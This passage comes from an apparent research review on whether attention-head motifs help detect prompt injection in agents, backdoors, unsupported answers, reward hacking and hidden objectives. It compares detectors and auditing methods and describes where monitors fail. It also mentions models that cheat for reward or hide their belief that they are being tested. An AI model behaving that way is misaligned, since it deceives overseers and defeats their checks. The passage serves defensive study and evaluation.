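| AgentDojo (agents) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| InjecAgent (agents) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

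When researchers have examples of the attacks they expect, a simple probe does about as well as the head-based detectors, except on InjecAgent. The head-based detectors do better when trained on one benchmark and tested on another. Averaged over all 12 such pairings, the probe scored 0.58, Attention Tracker 0.75 and AttnDA 0.79.

This is the clearest case in which looking at heads beats a probe. The result makes some sense, because where a head attends reveals less about the particular words in a text than the full activations do, so a detector based on attention has fewer accidental details to learn. But the probe was trained only on the last layer. Kawasaki and Lee cite other projects that trained probes on intermediate layers, and a probe there might have transferred better. HiddenLayer, a security company, sponsored the study.

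Kawasaki and Lee attribute the poor results on AgentDojo to the length and structure of the inputs, whereas Hung and colleagues had found that the length of the data hardly affected the focus score. Length alone can't fully explain the results. If long documents lowered every focus score by the same amount, attacks would still score below normal inputs and the AUROC would not change.

The weights that AttnDA learned for Qwen2 1.5B suggest a different reason. Two sets of weights from resampled AgentDojo data had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, but weights from AgentDojo and any other dataset had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17, so different heads seem to matter for agents. On AgentDojo, 41.7 per cent of heads gave the user's instruction more attention during an attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of these. The roles of individual heads remain uncertain because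 the AgentDojo test had only 51 examples and about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign when the researchers resampled the data.

This counts against treating the selected heads as a general motif. They respond to planted instructions in short texts, but an analyst who relied on them to do the same for an agent would miss most attacks.

Defenders can also detect injections from the agent's output. MELON, a method that Kawasaki and Lee describe, runs each step a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call probably came from something it read. MELON doubles the computation needed to run the agent but doesn't need access to its attention heads. Attention Tracker adds only milliseconds, but storing all the attention patterns in the usual way raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Peak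 memory with the probe was 2.2 gigabytes.

### Copying heads and unsupported answers

Detecting unsupported answers comes closer to using a catalogue. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. The model may still assert something the documents do not support. *ReDeEP* (2024) describes a way to detect this with copying heads, which researchers can identify from the weights without seeing any bad answers.

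The test uses the eigenvalues of a head's OV matrix. Suppose the matrix only rescales a direction $v$, so that

$$v\,W_{OV} = \lambda v.$$

When the head attends to a token whose vector contains $v$, it adds $\lambda v$ at the current position. If $\lambda$ is positive, the head writes more of what it read, which is copying. If $\lambda$ is negative, it writes the opposite, as we would expect from a copy-suppression head. A head with mostly positive eigenvalues is therefore a copying head.

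Copying heads bring the content of the documents into the residual stream where the model writes its answer. If these heads contribute little, the answer may come from the model's memory, so *ReDeEP* also examines the feedforward networks. This counts as using a motif as a detector because the researchers knew the operation and had a test for it in advance.

This evidence still gives the catalogue only limited support. The eigenvalue test covers only what a head writes, so it groups together heads that copy for very different reasons. An unsupported answer is a failure of reliability, whereas critics of the catalogue are usually more worried about deception or sabotage. A simple alternative is to give the documents and the answer to a second language model and ask whether the documents support the answer. That check would also catch an answer that copies the right passage but misreads it,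 which a measure of copying could easily miss.

Retrieval heads, a related motif, are identified by a behavioural test. Researchers hide a short, unusual answer (the "needle") in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model for it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copied into the answer, so a head that copied four tokens out of ten scores 0.4. *DeCoRe* (2024) uses these heads to reduce unsupported answers rather than to detect them. It compares the model's usual predictions with its predictions when the retrieval heads are masked, and favours the tokens that depend on those heads.

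### Backdoors and unusual attention patterns

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase that an attacker linked to bad behaviour during training. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) looks for signs of the trigger in the model's attention from generated text back to the prompt. In backdoored models, the heads' attention patterns were more alike when the prompt contained the trigger. The table gives the 99th percentile of the cosine similarity between these patterns for three kinds of backdoor.

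| Backdoor | Normal prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA | 0.930 | 0.995 |

The difference has the same direction in all three cases, but it does not show what the heads are doing. Two heads could each put 90 per cent of their attention on the first token as a sink and the remaining 10 per cent on different words. Their patterns would have a cosine similarity of 0.988, although they read nothing in common. Attention patterns could become more alike because many heads attend to the trigger, or because many heads have stopped reading anything. The method found its heads by comparing normal and triggered prompts, without using the catalogue.

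Simpler measures of attention can miss backdoors. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes attacks that deliberately change how some heads attend. On ordinary inputs, clean and backdoored models had similar average attention entropy, which measures how widely heads spread their attention. The altered heads did not stand out in how much they attended to special tokens either.

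An average over all heads is a weak test, because a large change in one head barely affects it. In a model with 144 heads, if the entropy of one head fell from 2.0 to zero, the average would fall by only 0.014. But the two results are also consistent, since the first study found unusual attention on prompts with the trigger and the second found nothing unusual on prompts without it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has only prompts without it, and may learn little from the heads until someone uses the backdoor. A monitor that runs while people use the model could still detect the backdoor when someone triggers it.

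### Detectors that do without head motifs

Many of the methods that safety teams now use to look inside models do not involve attention heads. These methods matter more as models' written reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Linear probes are the simplest of these methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing its task. Such cheating is much closer to the behaviour that worries critics than copying from the wrong document is. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result, built probes that detect the signal as the model works, without having to work out which heads or neurons produce it.

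A probe can detect bad behaviour without identifying the part of the model that controls it. Anthropic found that a probe built from a few simple questions could detect "sleeper agents", which are models with a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues later used the same six questions to find a direction in 16 backdoored models and tried to switch off the backdoors by steering along it. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. Head motifs could help to find the part of the model that controls the behaviour.

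Neurons in the feedforward networks can also be used to detect unsafe behaviour. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the activations of a set of "safety neurons" can predict whether a response will contain harmful content before the model starts writing it. The researchers found these neurons by searching for ones linked to safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead chose neurons by what they already appeared to do, based on the texts that activate them, automatic descriptions and readouts of their effects.

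Neurons that Shone and Dunlap chose in this way generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons needed no labels, so they might be the better choice for a kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet.

The catalogue's supporters would like to show that describing an attention head in advance helps detect harm, as describing a neuron can. This works for neurons partly because a neuron can represent a topic. A neuron that responds to descriptions of weapons is an obvious candidate for a detector, but there is no equally obvious reason to monitor an induction head.

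Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the originals. Some of the finetuned models had backdoors, and others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The comparison helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours from the weights, but it requires a copy of the model from before finetuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

Auditing exercises provide a fairer test of such methods because the auditors do not know what they are looking for. In a 2025 exercise, four teams examined a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of them found it, using methods that included sparse-autoencoder features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25* points out that blind testing keeps researchers from unconsciously choosing methods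 they know will succeed. The result supports learned features as one useful tool among several, but it does not prove that anyone needed to look inside the model, since searching the training data also worked.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool in which one copy of a language model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its output. The training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the auditors checked their findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned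 model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it, even when they could not see the model's training data.

Methods that don't use head motifs have helped with real audits and blind tests, while the catalogue of motifs has had no comparable success. This may be partly because safety teams have spent far more time on probes and learned features than on trying to use head motifs in an audit.

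### Does harmful text use different machinery?

There is also a general reason to expect little from head motifs as detectors:

1. The operations in the catalogue, such as copying a token or continuing a sequence, are useful for almost any text.
2. A model therefore uses them in much the same way whether the text is harmful or not.
3. So knowing that one of these heads is active says almost nothing about whether the text is harmful.

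Bayes' rule makes the last step precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{active})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

If an induction head is active on 30 per cent of harmful texts and 30 per cent of harmless ones, the last fraction is 1, and seeing the head active does not change the probability that the text is harmful.

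The evidence mostly supports the second premise. A model does not seem to need new parts to behave badly. The same heads choose the wrong option under harm pressure and the right option on ordinary questions. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning, including finetuning that planted hidden behaviour, reuses functions that neurons had acquired in the original training.

Defenders of the catalogue can accept all this and reply that the useful information is what a head moves and from where, not whether the head is active. Suppose one agent is summarising a news report about fraud that quotes the words "transfer the money today", and another is about to obey the same words on a malicious web page. A probe for instructions in the text would respond to both. A probe at the point where the agent chooses its next action could show that the second agent is about to transfer money, but it might not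 show whether the request came from the user or the web page. A copying head's attention could show where the request came from.

This reply is good in principle, and Attention Tracker's success on short texts gives it some support. But attention does not reliably show where information started, because earlier heads may already have moved it. In the passage about Zambia, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had written information about Zambia there. In a long tool result, the model may similarly have copied parts of the user's instruction onto tokens in the data. A head that attends to those tokens would be using the user's instruction, but its attention would appear to be only on the data. This may be one reason the focus score fails on agents, but nobody has tested it.

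In this reply, much of the credit also goes to features. In the harm-pressure study, the researchers used the known heads to decide where to look, but they learned that harm was involved from the features that affected the attention scores. A catalogue alone would have shown only that the heads were attending to the wrong option.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to arrange. Anthropic's AuditBench contains 56 models in which researchers have planted hidden behaviours. Two groups of auditors could receive the same probes and learned features, and one could also receive tests for known head motifs. If that group found more of the hidden behaviours, or found them sooner, this would show that the catalogue helps with detection, which has not yet been tested. The planted behaviours would need to come from several training methods, because *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that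 the method strongly affects how easy such models are to interpret.
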